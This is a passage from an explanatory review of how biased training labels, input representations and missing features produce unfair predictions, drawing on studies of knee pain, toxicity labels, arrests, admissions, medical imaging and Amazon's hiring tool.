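Much of the pain that the grades left unexplained therefore corresponded to something visible in the knee X-rays. The network predicted pain better than the grades did even among patients of the same race, which it could not have done just by recognising race from the X-ray and predicting more pain for Black patients. It also kept its advantage when the researchers rounded its scores into five levels, so the advantage did not come only from having finer-grained scores.

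This study tests the effect of labels less directly than the experiments on health costs, because it compared a network with radiologists, which changed both the label and the reader of the X-ray. The network also learned to predict the radiologists' grades as a secondary task, so it did not learn from pain alone.

In one experiment, the researchers separated the effect of the label from that of the training data's make-up by removing every Black patient from the training set and training the network on pain again. The network still accounted for 2.3 times as much of the racial gap as the radiologists' grades did. When they trained it on sets of the same size that included Black patients, the figure averaged 4.9 times. The pain label therefore helped even without Black patients in the training set, but it helped about twice as much with them, so both the label and underrepresentation mattered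 in this case.

Reported pain is also an imperfect label, since stress and mood affect it. This is partly mitigated because the network's only input is the X-ray, so it can learn only those causes of pain that leave some trace there. Whether pain is the right target also depends on the decision. A surgeon needs to know whether an operation would help, which is different from how much the knee hurts. The researchers simulated a rule under which patients could have surgery if they had both severe pain and a severe X-ray. Replacing the grades with the network's ratings, while rating the same total number of knees as severe, raised the share of Black patients' knees that qualified from 11% to 22%. The researchers could not test whether those patients would have been better off.

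### Dialect in toxicity labels

Social media companies find abusive posts with classifiers trained on posts that people have labelled. People can read the same words differently, particularly if one of them does not speak the dialect. In 2019, Sap and others found that annotators were less likely to call a tweet toxic if they knew it was in African American English. Models trained on the usual labels, given without this information, flagged more posts by Black authors.

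Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, compared two ways of dealing with biased labels: changing how the model learns from them, and changing the labels themselves. They used about 86,000 tweets, 32,000 of which annotators had labelled toxic, and fine-tuned the same pretrained language model, RoBERTa-large, each time.

The researchers trained the model together with a helper model that saw only each tweet's estimated dialect. The helper accounted for whatever dialect alone could predict, which encouraged the main model to rely on other evidence. They discarded the helper after training. They also tried filtering the data, for example by keeping only the third of the tweets that an earlier model had found hardest to learn.

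The researchers changed labels on the assumption that a tweet and its translation into another dialect should have the same one. They used GPT-3, a 2020 language model, to translate tweets labelled toxic from African American English into a dialect more typical of white Americans. If a classifier labelled the translation non-toxic, they gave the original tweet that label too. This changed 954 of 8,260 labels, or 12%.

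Zhou and colleagues tested the models in two ways. The first column of figures below shows the share of non-toxic tweets in African American English that each model wrongly flagged. The other columns show results on a separate collection of tweets by people who had stated their race.

| Method | Wrongly flagged, African American English | Flagged, white authors | Flagged, Black authors | Gap in points |
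|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original labels | 16.8% | 7.2% | 12.6% | 5.4 |
| Training with a helper model | 16.1% | 7.5% | 12.6% | 5.1 |
| Keeping the hardest third | 13.7% | 6.4% | 11.7% | 5.3 |
| Corrected labels | 12.7% | 6.9% | 10.6% | 3.7 |

Corrected labels did best on both tests. They reduced the gap between Black and white authors by about a third, while the helper model barely changed it. Another filtering method narrowed the gap to 4.3 points but did not reduce the number of wrongly flagged tweets.

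Training on corrected labels slightly lowered the model's F1 score on the ordinary test set, from 92.3 to 91.6. F1 combines how many of the toxic tweets a model finds with how often its flags are right. The drop is not good evidence that the model got worse, because the test set has the same biased labels as the original training data.

The size of the improvement is uncertain for several reasons. All the corrections changed labels from toxic to non-toxic for tweets in one dialect, so a model trained on them would probably flag fewer of those tweets even if many of the corrections were wrong. When three of the authors checked 50 of the changes, they agreed with 84% on average. The classifiers that judged the translations were trained on the original annotators' labels. The comparison by race also assumes that Black and white authors write toxic tweets equally often. Even so, two-thirds of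 the gap remained, and the experiment does not show whether this was due to other bad labels, the model's features or a real difference in what people wrote.

Zhou and colleagues presented the translation method as a demonstration and warned against using it in practice, partly because GPT-3 had probably seen little African American English. They recommended recruiting annotators who speak the dialect. The translation model and the classifier are now several generations old, so the exact percentages are weak evidence about a system built today.

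### Arrest as a label for crime

Courts in the United States use risk assessments to help decide, for example, whether to detain someone before trial. The assessments are meant to predict whether the person will commit another crime, but the label is usually whether police arrest them again, because nobody has a full record of who commits crimes.

Suppose that 30% of the people released in each of two neighbourhoods go on to commit a crime. Police arrest half of the offenders in one neighbourhood and a quarter in the other, so the rearrest rates are 15% and 7.5%. A model that uses neighbourhood as an input will correctly predict a rearrest rate twice as high in the heavily policed neighbourhood, even though people there are no more likely to offend. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) makes the same point. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues showed in a simulation that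 a model with more features can predict arrests better than a simpler model while predicting offending worse.

A common response is to use only arrests for violent crimes as the label, on the view that police pursue serious crimes more evenly. This leaves fewer positive cases to learn from, so *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* describes a trade-off between the amount of data and how meaningful they are.

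*On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (2021) examined whether arrests for violent crime are a reliable measure of violent offending. It compared arrests with offences in the National Incident-Based Reporting System, in which US police forces record crimes whether or not they arrest anyone. The chance that a violent crime led to an arrest varied with the characteristics of the crime, including the offender's race. Two people who are equally likely to commit a violent crime may therefore have different chances of a violent rearrest, so narrowing the label to violent crime doesn't guarantee that it is fair. The group at a disadvantage may vary by type of crime, so correcting for the difference would not necessarily lower Black defendants' scores.

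This evidence indicates that the arrest label is biased, but it is weaker than the evidence about health costs in one respect, because no one retrained a model on a better label to see how much the disparity would change. That experiment is hard to run because a crime report without an arrest may describe the offender but usually does not identify them, so researchers cannot attach the crime to a particular defendant's record. They can instead vary the amount of label bias they assume, as *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (2020) did for COMPAS.

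Police records are also an incomplete measure of crime. They leave out crimes that nobody reports, and victims' willingness to call the police may differ between groups.

### How common are labels like these?

Obermeyer and colleagues concluded from their experiments that labels are "the key determinant of both predictive quality and predictive bias". They have strong evidence that the label caused most of the racial bias in the algorithm they studied. But they kept the inputs the same throughout, so they did not measure how much improving the inputs would have helped. Their conclusion about prediction in general goes further than their data.

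Researchers tend to relabel data when they already suspect the label and have another measurement to compare it with. The hospital had laboratory results as well as bills, and the knee study had patients' own reports of pain. Researchers have little reason to run the experiment on a model with a sound label. The average effect in published relabelling studies is therefore probably larger than the effect of relabelling a typical model.

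Many bad labels may go unnoticed because developers usually test a model against the same kind of label they trained it on, as Coston (2026) points out in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*. One of Coston's examples is a British government system for detecting welfare fraud. Its label recorded whether a claim contained an inaccuracy, so it treated honest mistakes as fraud. Investigators later found that the system's errors varied with people's age and disability. The label is a plausible cause of the disparity, but confirming this would require retraining the system on cases of proven fraud.

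Some guidance now has reviewers check labels before a problem comes to light. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models*, written for health care, has them ask whether the prediction target is an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs, and uses the cost algorithm as its example of label bias. If hospitals checked every model they use this way and tested an alternative label wherever one exists, the results would give a much better estimate of how common label bias is than a collection of known failures can.

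## How do label bias and the representation combine?

The relabelling experiments could not measure how much of the harm from a bad label depends on the input representation. In the example with groups A and B, the reviewers' verdicts no longer produced a disparity once the model could not distinguish the groups. Islev and colleagues expressed this relationship as a formula and tested it on admissions data.

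### A formula for the combined effect

Suppose the recorded label is $Y' = Y + B$, where $Y$ is the true target and $B$ is an error that the raters add. Let $\beta_m$ and $\beta_f$ be the average errors for men and women. The formula needs only the assumption that, within each group, the error is unrelated to anything in the application. Raters who favour men would then add the same amount, on average, to the scores of strong and weak male applicants.

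A perfect predictor of the recorded label gives each applicant the average label of everyone with the same representation $R$. This is their average true score plus their average error. Since the error depends only on group, the average error is $\beta_m$ times the share of those people who are men plus $\beta_f$ times the share who are women. Writing $\pi(R)$ for the share who are men, and $\mu(R)$ for the prediction the model would make if it had learned from the true target, the score is

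$$\nu(R) = \mu(R) + \beta_f + (\beta_m-\beta_f)\,\pi(R).$$

A counterfactual audit subtracts the score of an application's female version from that of its male version. The constant $\beta_f$ cancels, which leaves

$$\text{gap}(\nu) = \text{gap}(\mu) + (\beta_m-\beta_f)\times E[\pi(R_{\text{male version}})-\pi(R_{\text{female version}})].$$

The baseline, $\text{gap}(\mu)$, is the gap that the audit would find in a model trained on true labels, and it can be nonzero. The difference $\beta_m-\beta_f$ measures how much the labels favour men. The last factor, the encoding term, measures how much the audit's edits change the probability, given the representation, that the applicant is a man.

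The label difference and the encoding term multiply, so neither can add to the gap alone. If the labels favour men by two points and the encoding term is 0.9, together they add 1.8 points. Either correcting the labels or using a representation that the edits could not change would remove all 1.8 points, so there is no sensible way to divide them between the two causes.

This conclusion depends on what we assume about the raters. Suppose they instead mark down anyone who has taken a career break, and women take more breaks than men. The labels would still be biased against women on average, but the model could learn the penalty from the career breaks alone. Swapping names and pronouns would then not change the score, so the audit would miss the bias.

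### The admissions experiment

Islev and colleagues biased the admissions scores by adding errors that favour men by an average of $2b$ points, with $b$ between 0 and 2.5. For the audit, language models swapped gendered details in the text, including family terms such as "daughter" and organisations such as sororities. Each new name came from a past applicant from the same country. The researchers then computed text embeddings for the original and swapped versions and scored them with a linear model trained on the biased labels.

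The encoding term was 0.912, so the edits moved the predicted probability of being a man by 91 percentage points on average. The 99.6% AUC for predicting gender from the embeddings instead concerns the original applications. If a representation revealed gender only through applicants' choice of university courses, it could have a high AUC and an encoding term near zero, because the audit does not edit courses.

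The baseline model, trained on the original scores, gave the female version of an application 0.67 points more than the male version, even though those scores were treated as the truth. Islev and colleagues suggest that the embeddings left out relevant information that correlates with gender, a problem known as omitted-variable bias.

At $b=1$, the formula gives

$$2 \times 1 \times 0.912 - 0.67 \approx 1.15,$$

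so the male version of an application scores 1.15 points more than the female version. Most applicants' original scores lay between 10 and 17, so this is a large difference. At the highest setting, $b=2.5$, the predicted gap is 3.89 points. The gaps the researchers measured matched the formula almost perfectly.

The two terms cancel at about $b=0.37$. The labels would then favour men by 0.73 points, but the embeddings' tilt towards women would offset this, so the audit would show no gap. An audit that shows no gap therefore doesn't prove that the labels are fair.

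The researchers imagined admitting the top-scoring 20% of applicants. The share of women in this class fell steeply as $b$ grew, and was almost zero at $b=2.5$. The average true score of the class also fell, because less qualified men took the places of more qualified women.

The formula matches the data closely partly because the researchers generated the label errors themselves, in exactly the form the formula assumes, and treated the admissions officers' original scores as the truth. The experiment shows that ordinary text embeddings carry enough information about gender to pass on nearly all of such a bias, but not that real admissions officers are biased in this way.

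### Changing the representation and keeping the labels

If the labels cannot be corrected, the formula suggests reducing the encoding term. One way to do this is orthogonalisation, which removes information from the representation until it is independent of gender. Any admissions rule based on such a representation admits male and female applicants at the same rate. If the women who apply are better qualified on average, this penalises them. Islev and colleagues rejected the method for this reason, without testing it.

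They tested redaction, which removes signs of gender before computing the embedding, for instance by replacing "he" with "they" and names with placeholders. This makes the male and female versions of an application identical, so the audit gap is zero by construction. But a model could still predict gender from the redacted applications with an AUC of 81.2%, using subtler patterns in the text.

This matters because the average scores of real men and women can differ even if the audit gap is zero. Averaging the equation for $\nu(R)$ over each group shows that label bias adds

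$$(\beta_m-\beta_f)\times\big(E[\pi(R)\mid \text{man}]-E[\pi(R)\mid \text{woman}]\big)$$

to that difference. Redaction makes the second factor smaller, but it stays above zero for as long as the representation helps to predict gender. A model trained on redacted applications can therefore still favour men because of biased labels, although it will pass the audit.

Marginalisation keeps the original embeddings, but scores the male and female versions of each application and takes a weighted average. This also guarantees a zero audit gap. In the admissions data, the embedding model had scored the female version higher, which partly made up for information about women that the embeddings lacked. Averaging removed that advantage, and the method admitted fewer women and a less academically prepared class than the best alternative did.

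That alternative was a rubric embedding. Instead of removing gender from a general-purpose embedding, the researchers built a new representation containing only what admissions staff considered relevant. It had 396 items:

- 335 on academic record, such as grades in particular subjects
- 39 on letters of recommendation
- 14 on essay quality
- 8 on work history

OpenAI's GPT-5 models scored every applicant on each item. A model trained on these scores had an audit gap of almost zero at every level of $b$. The classes it selected were also the most gender-balanced and had the highest true scores.

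These results fill in the comparison proposed earlier, which varies the labels and the representation separately. The table gives the audit gap in points, where a positive gap means the model favours men.

| Training labels | Text embeddings | Rubric embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Original scores | −0.67 | about 0 |
| Biased scores ($b=1$) | 1.15 | about 0 |

Correcting the labels alone replaces an advantage for men with a smaller one for women, while changing the representation alone removes the gap. These results don't establish the representation as the main cause, because with text embeddings, switching from the original to the biased labels shifts the gap by 1.82 points. The representation also determines whether the model can respond to the audit's edits at all, so this measure favours fixing the representation.

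Biased labels can still affect a rubric model through the weights it learns. Islev and colleagues give the example that if women do more public service and the labels understate women's quality, the model will give public service too little weight. The effect was probably small in their data, because the share of women admitted stayed stable as $b$ grew.

The test also suited the rubric unusually well. The rubric was written with help from admissions staff at the programme whose scores served as the ground truth, and those scores depend almost entirely on things the rubric records. A rubric would do worse in a field where experts cannot list what matters, or where their list is unfair. A rubric that excludes group membership is also unsuitable for some medical predictions, because group membership can help estimate a patient's risk.

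### Flipped labels and missing people

The admissions experiment covers one dataset and one kind of label error. Ceccon and colleagues ran the two tests described earlier on eight pairings of a dataset with a protected attribute. One test flips the disadvantaged group's positive labels, and the other removes members of that group from the training data. They measured the equal-opportunity gap on unaltered test data, where a positive gap means that the model favours the advantaged group.

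The table shows the most extreme version of each change. Its second column gives the AUC for predicting group membership from the other inputs, which measures how strong the proxy features are.

| Data and attribute | AUC for group | Original gap | Group removed from training | All its positive labels flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH chest X-rays, gender | 0.998 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.48 |
| Adult (income), marital status | 0.989 | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.63 |
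| Crime (by community), ethnicity | 0.985 | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.67 |
| Adult (income), gender | 0.935 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.55 |
| Fitzpatrick17k (skin conditions), skin type | 0.895 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.28 |
| German (credit), age | 0.794 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.25 |
| Compas (reoffending), race | 0.694 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| Folktables (employment), race | 0.682 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.09 |

In the chest X-rays, flipping every positive label for women raised the gap from 0.01 to 0.48. The share of women's conditions that the network found fell from 44% to 3%. Removing all the women from training raised the gap only to 0.06, probably because most signs of disease look alike in men and women, so a network can learn them from correctly labelled men.

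Removing a group was sometimes harmful. In the income data, removing all the women raised the gender gap from 0.08 to 0.21 with logistic regression, and from 0.10 to 0.30 with a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees. Removing 80% of the women had little effect on either model, so a small number of correctly labelled examples seems to have been enough to prevent most of the increase.

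Ceccon and colleagues also tested whether leaving a group out might be better than including it with slightly biased labels. They flipped 20% of the disadvantaged group's positive labels, then compared training with the whole group to training without it. Leaving the group out gave a smaller gap in six of the eight pairings. But this is weak evidence for excluding people, because most of the differences were smaller than the variation between runs, and the only clear one was a difference of 0.13 for marital status.

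Label bias usually did more harm than underrepresentation in these experiments, but, like the census result, this finding doesn't show how much the quality of the input representation matters. To compare that quality with label bias, researchers would have to make the features less informative for one group without changing the labels or the number of people. Flipping all of a group's labels is also not equivalent to removing all its members, because the first gives the model false information about the group and the second gives it none.

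### Why proxy strength changes the result

The four pairings with the strongest proxies had the largest gaps after the flips, while the two with the weakest showed no significant change. A version of the earlier formula for yes-or-no labels explains why. If the researchers flip a share $f$ of the positive labels in the disadvantaged group $d$, a perfect predictor of the new labels gives the score

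$$P(Y'=1\mid x) = P(Y=1\mid x) - f\times P(A=d\mid x)\times P(Y=1\mid x, A=d).$$

The flip rate is multiplied by the probability that a person with inputs $x$ belongs to the disadvantaged group. With strong proxies, this probability is near one for members and near zero for everyone else, so only the group's scores fall. Both groups' scores fall when the proxies are weak, because the probability is then similar for everyone.

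This happened in Compas, where a positive label means that a defendant did not reoffend. When Ceccon and colleagues flipped all the positive labels for Black defendants, the model's true positive rate fell from 0.68 to 0.07 for Black defendants and from 0.85 to 0.22 for white defendants. The gap between the groups barely changed because the model became nearly useless for both. Another type of classifier had a true positive rate of zero for both groups, and therefore no gap.

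In Folktables, which also has weak proxies, the rates fell much less, from 0.79 to 0.66 for the disadvantaged group and from 0.83 to 0.75 for the other. Group size helps explain the difference. Based on the group sizes and positive rates that Ceccon and colleagues list, the flips removed about a third of all positive labels in Compas but only about a tenth in Folktables.

Datasets differ in many ways besides their proxies, so the pattern across the eight pairings could be a coincidence. To test this, the researchers varied proxy strength within a dataset by repeatedly deleting the feature that correlated most with the protected attribute. As the proxies weakened, flipping labels widened the gap less. This change was larger in the income data, which started with strong proxies, than in Folktables. However, a smaller gap can also mean that the harm has spread to everyone, as the Compas results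 suggest.

Sharma, Deshpande and Ratn (2023), in *On Comparing Fair Classifiers under Data Bias*, had earlier flipped labels in four datasets, including Compas and the income data. They found that plain logistic regression stayed relatively stable, often more so than methods designed for fairness. This is compatible with the large effects in the table because logistic regression was stable relative to those other methods, some of which varied widely. Their main measure also averages the gap in true positive rates with the gap in false positive rates, which could make the effect look smaller.

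Medical images allow a further test because some reveal much more about a patient's group than others. Jones, Roschewitz and Glocker (2023), in *The Role of Subgroup Separability in Group-Fair Medical Image Classification*, measured how well networks could predict age, sex, race or skin type from images, across eleven combinations of dataset and attribute. The AUC ranged from 0.642 for sex in retinal photographs to 0.986 for sex in one set of chest X-rays. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) describes this property as how much sensitive information the image encodes "to begin with", before any training for the diagnostic task.

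Jones and colleagues then marked 25% of the diseased patients in one group as healthy, trained new networks, and tested them on the original labels. Where the AUC for predicting group was below 0.9, they found no statistically significant loss of accuracy for either group. Above 0.9, the mislabelled group lost more accuracy as the AUC rose, while the other group's accuracy mostly did not fall. But every pairing above 0.9 came from chest X-rays, so something else about those images might explain part of the difference.

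As in the segmentation study mentioned earlier, the labels also changed the representation. The researchers froze each trained network and refitted only its last layer to predict the patient's group. In networks trained on the biased labels, the internal features encoded more about the group when the images contained more information about it. Networks trained on the original labels showed no significant relationship of this kind. Training on biased labels led the networks to extract group membership because it helped predict which patients the labels would miss.

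The two factors in the product are therefore not always independent. They were independent in the admissions experiment because the supplier had already trained the embedding model.

### Group size and the choice of threshold

Stanley, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability*, avoided comparing different kinds of images by using a single collection of about 192,000 mammograms. They trained networks to tell dense breast tissue from less dense tissue. In one version, they grouped the images by the three manufacturers of the imaging machines, which a network could identify perfectly. In another, they split the images into three random groups, which a network could not tell apart.

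The researchers biased the labels of one group at a time. For 30% of the group's patients in the less extreme of the two dense categories, they relabelled the images as not dense. They used separate validation images to set the classifier's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 10% of the non-dense images as dense, once using correct validation labels and once using biased ones. The table shows the share of dense images that the classifier correctly identified in the group with biased labels.

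| Group with biased labels | Share of images | No label bias | Biased training, correct validation labels | Biased training, biased validation labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random third | 33% | 91.6% | 91.0% | 82.6% |
| Fujifilm | 2.7% | 92.3% | 75.0% | 72.8% |
| GE | 8.3% | 91.4% | 78.0% | 72.6% |
| Hologic | 89.0% | 91.5% | 89.8% | 51.8% |

When the mislabelled group was small and easy to identify, as with Fujifilm and GE, the model's performance fell sharply on that group and barely changed on the others. Correct validation labels did not help much, because images from the majority group largely determined the threshold. When the mislabelled group was a random third of the images, the model performed about equally on all three random groups, as the formula predicts.

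The Hologic results show how much the threshold can matter. Biased training lowered the scores of dense images across most of the dataset, but a threshold set with correct labels was also lower, so the network still found 89.8% of the dense Hologic images. When the validation labels were biased too, many dense images were labeled non-dense, and detecting them counted as a false positive. This led to a higher threshold, and the network missed almost half of the dense Hologic images. The detection rates for GE and Fujifilm images also fell, to about 83% and 84%.

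The same biased training labels can therefore be nearly harmless or very harmful, depending on a decision made after training. However, Stanley and colleagues used brands of machine as their groups, tested only one rate of mislabelling in one direction, and assumed that the original density labels were correct.

### When an extra feature makes predictions worse

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues proved that when labels are biased, adding a feature that helps to predict the recorded label can make predictions of the true target worse. This can happen with any such feature, not only those that reveal group membership. The common "kitchen sink" approach of including every available feature is therefore risky, although developers often assume that extra information will at worst be ignored.

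Let $X$ be the features already in the model and $Z$ an extra feature. Let $\hat{Y}_{X}$ and $\hat{Y}_{X,Z}$ be the best predictions of the recorded label $Y'$ without and with $Z$. The change in squared error on the true target $Y$ from adding $Z$ is

$$E[(\hat{Y}_{X,Z}-Y)^2]-E[(\hat{Y}_{X}-Y)^2] = G - 2\,E[\mathrm{Cov}(\hat{Y}_{X,Z},Y\mid X)],$$

where $G = E[\mathrm{Var}(Y'\mid X)]-E[\mathrm{Var}(Y'\mid X,Z)]$ is the amount by which $Z$ reduces the error on the recorded label. $G$ is never negative, so on the recorded label an extra feature never hurts a perfect predictor.

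If the labels are accurate, the average covariance equals $G$, and the error on the truth also falls by $G$. With biased labels, the covariance can be smaller. The extra feature improves predictions of the truth only if the covariance is more than half of $G$. If the covariance is zero or negative, a feature that improves predictions of the label always worsens predictions of the truth. In a linear model, this happens when the feature, among people with the same $X$, is unrelated to the truth or related to it in the opposite direction from the label.

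Zanger-Tishler and colleagues illustrate this with policing. In their model, a person's past arrests depend on past behaviour and on how heavily police patrol the neighbourhood. Future arrests depend on future behaviour and on the same patrols. All the variables have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. Suppose the neighbourhood has no effect on behaviour, and that three effects each have a strength of 0.4: that of policing on arrests, that of behaviour on arrests, and the link between past and future behaviour. Their equations then give these mean squared errors for models trained to predict future arrests:

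| Inputs | Error on future arrests | Error on future behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Past arrests | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Past arrests and neighbourhood | 0.84 | 1.14 |

The larger model predicts behaviour less accurately than guessing the average for everyone, which would give an error of 1.

Suppose two people have the same number of past arrests, but one lives in a heavily policed area. That person probably offended less often, because fewer offences lead to the same record there. They are therefore less likely to offend in future, but heavy policing makes them more likely to be arrested. A model trained to predict arrests learns to raise their score when it should lower it.

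The researchers then simulated offending under a range of assumptions, using records of 25,918 felony arrests in a large US county. Leaving out neighbourhood gave better predictions of offending when people from heavily policed areas were less likely to offend than others of the same age with the same number of arrests. Including it was better when people from those areas were sufficiently more likely to offend. The best choice of inputs therefore depends on how offending differs between these groups, which cannot be determined from the arrest data.

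The health-cost data allow a more direct test because they include a measure of health. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues trained two models on the synthetic patient records, both with cost as the label. One model used 150 inputs, including current health, past costs and demographic details. The other used only the 128 inputs that described current health. At every programme size they tried, the smaller model selected more patients who had at least three chronic diseases in the following year. It also selected more Black patients.

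Removing inputs helped even with the biased label left in place, which qualifies the lesson of the relabelling experiment on the same hospital's data. The past-cost features had helped the model predict who would be expensive, the part of the label that had little to do with illness.

The admissions experiment produced the same pattern. Islev and colleagues trained a model on the text embeddings and the rubric together. It predicted the biased scores more accurately than the rubric model did, but predicted the original scores less accurately.

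Models with fewer features are not better in general. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues also prove that extra features cannot make a perfect predictor worse if the label differs from the truth only by random error unrelated to the features. When the error is systematic, a developer needs to know how a feature relates to the truth before deciding whether to include it. The researchers suggest measuring the true target for a small sample of people. The sample may be too small to train a model on, but it can show which set of features predicts the truth better.

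## When are the labels sound and the model still biased?

In *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018) found that a model predicting in-hospital deaths from clinical notes had different error rates for different ethnic groups. Whether a patient died in hospital is about as reliable a label as a model can learn from, so cleaner labels could hardly have closed that gap.

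### Noise, statistical bias and variance

Chen and colleagues assume that the labels are sound and ask why a model still makes more errors for one group. They split each group's average error into three parts:

- Noise is the error that the best possible predictor would still make with the given features.
- Statistical bias is the distance between that best prediction and the model's typical prediction over many possible training sets. It arises when the model is too simple, as when someone fits a straight line to a curve, and has nothing to do with prejudice.
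- Variance is the error that comes from having learned from one particular training set. It is usually larger when data are scarce.

Let $N_a$, $B_a$ and $V_a$ be these three parts for group $a$. Under squared error, the disparity between groups 0 and 1 is

$$\Gamma = |(N_0-N_1)+(B_0-B_1)+(V_0-V_1)|.$$

A similar formula holds for yes-or-no errors, with weights on the noise and variance terms.

More examples from a group reduce the model's variance on that group, and a more flexible model can reduce its statistical bias, but neither reduces noise. Suppose half of the men and half of the women who apply for a job are suitable, and the only feature is a count of unbroken years of employment. The best rule based on this count is right for 90% of men but only 70% of women, because it misjudges women who took time off to raise children. More data or a better algorithm can only bring the model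 closer to that rule's error rates of 10% for men and 30% for women.

The formula gives the same result in the general case. The best predictor has no statistical bias or variance, so its disparity is $|N_0-N_1|$. Another model with the same features can reach equality only by adding errors that offset this difference. In the example, the company could reverse a random quarter of its predictions for men, which would raise their error rate to 30% and help nobody. The alternative is to measure something that predicts women's suitability better.

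The decomposition can't show whether the labels are accurate. If raters made more random mistakes about women, it would count those mistakes as noise. It would not detect a consistent bias shared by the training and test labels.

### Income, deaths and book reviews

Chen and colleagues first trained a random forest on census income data, leaving gender out of the inputs. The model missed 44.8% of the high-earning women and 38.8% of the high-earning men, and wrongly classed 3.3% of the other women and 11.1% of the other men as high earners. Increasing the training set from 1,000 to 10,000 people cut the gap in missed high earners by 40%. By extending the trend, they estimated that with unlimited data this gap would settle at about 4 percentage points, and the gap in false positives at about 8.

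One method estimated the noise at between 10% and 19% for men and between 4% and 7% for women. Noise depends on how common the outcome is as well as on how well the features predict it. High earners were about three times as common among the men, so even a model that predicted no one was a high earner would be wrong about three times as often for men. The higher noise for men therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the features describe them badly.

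The errors among executives and managers point more directly to the features. The model missed 41.2% of the high-earning women in these jobs but only 15.7% of the men. In all other occupations, the rates were much closer, at 54.3% for women and 46.1% for men. Chen and colleagues suggest that the features explain managers' pay better for men than for women, and that finer job categories might help, but they did not test this.

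In the hospital data, neither base rates nor group sizes explain the differences in error rates well. Black and Hispanic patients died at similar rates, 10.9% and 10.3%, but the model's error rates for them were very different. White patients made up 71% of the 25,879 patients, yet the model was most accurate for Hispanic patients, who made up 3%. Among cancer patients, error rates ranged from 12% to 30% across ethnic groups. Adding training data did not reliably reduce these errors, so the researchers recommended adding features such as laboratory results and a fuller medical history.

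Book reviews gave the opposite result. The model predicted a reader's rating from the text of a review, and only 18% of the 13,244 reviews were of books by women. The mean squared error was 0.358 for reviews of women's books and 0.224 for reviews of men's. Adding features lowered the error but did not narrow the gap. When the researchers kept the number of reviews of men's books fixed and added reviews of women's books, the error for women's books fell well below the error for men's. Underrepresentation was therefore the main problem here, whereas the hospital results suggest that the notes contained less useful information about some groups.

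### When gender stands in for a missing trait

Missing information can also make a model score two equally qualified people differently. Suppose public service adds two points to an applicant's quality, and 60% of women but only 30% of men have done it. The labels are exactly right and the groups are otherwise alike. If the representation includes gendered words but omits public service, the best model scores a woman 0.6 points higher than an otherwise identical man, because $2\times(0.6-0.3)=0.6$. It underrates a man who has done public service by 1.4 points and a woman with the same record by only 0.8.

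This is omitted-variable bias. Islev and colleagues derive its size for a linear model. Let $s$ be the average change in the representation when a counterfactual audit turns the female version of an application into the male version, and let $\alpha$ be the weights of the best linear model. The audit gap is

$$\text{gap} = s^\top \alpha = s^\top\,\mathrm{Var}(R)^{-1}\,\mathrm{Cov}(R,Y).$$

The labels in this formula are the true target $Y$, so the gap doesn't depend on anyone having judged unfairly. The gap is nonzero when the weights on the features the audit changes don't cancel out. In the example, adding public service to the representation would reduce the weight on gendered words to zero.

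Similarly, in the admissions experiment, adding the rubric to the text embeddings removed almost all of the 0.67-point advantage for female versions, although the embeddings still revealed gender.

### What went wrong with Amazon's hiring tool?

The same mechanism would penalise women if the missing trait were more common among men, so Islev and colleagues question whether biased hiring decisions caused the bias in Amazon's tool.

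Dastin (2018), in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, reported that Amazon built 500 models for particular jobs and locations. The models learned from résumés Amazon received over ten years, mostly from men, and recognised some 50,000 terms. The tool penalised the word "women's" and downgraded graduates of two women's colleges.

Dastin does not say what label the models learned to predict, which could have been a hiring decision, a manager's rating or something else. Goodman argues in *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women* (American Civil Liberties Union) that a tool looking for résumés like those in its training data will reproduce the existing workforce. In that case, the label was in effect resemblance to past candidates or employees, which is a poor proxy for ability even if it was recorded correctly.

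Some details suggest that the representation was poor. The models gave little weight to skills that most applicants shared, such as writing code, and favoured verbs like "executed" that were more common on male engineers' résumés. They often recommended unqualified people, and Dastin describes the results as almost random. But labels that had little to do with ability could have produced the same behaviour.

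The omitted-variable explanation also assumes that, among applicants with otherwise similar résumés, those who mentioned "women's" were weaker on average in some relevant way that the terms did not capture. Nobody has shown this to be true. If Amazon had held women to a higher standard when hiring, a model trained on accurate records of employees' performance might even have favoured them, as in Rambachan and Roth's reversal.

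To decide between the explanations, an investigator would first need to know the label. If it was a hiring decision, they could compare it with an independent measure of ability, such as coding tests marked without names. Rejecting women more often than men with the same results would be evidence of label bias. The investigator could then retrain the models in two ways:

- Keep the labels and add the test results and a detailed work history to the inputs. If the penalty on "women's" disappears, it was probably standing in for missing information.
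- Keep the inputs and use the test results as the labels. If the penalty remains, biased hiring decisions can't be its only cause.

Amazon instead edited the tool to treat those terms neutrally. That could remove the visible penalty, but it didn't show what caused it, and the tool could still use other gendered words as proxies. The company had disbanded the team by the start of 2017.

### Faces and voices

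Two well-known studies found large gaps on tasks where the right answer is usually easy to record. Both measured commercial products from 2020 or earlier, so their figures are better evidence about causes than about current systems.

In 2017, Buolamwini and Gebru tested three services that classified faces as male or female (*Gender Shades*, 2018). They used photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The table shows the error rates.

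| Service | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

A shortage of darker-skinned faces in the training data is a plausible cause. In two existing face datasets that researchers used for testing, 79.6% and 86.2% of the people had lighter skin. But the companies did not disclose their training data, so Buolamwini and Gebru could not check it for a shortage.

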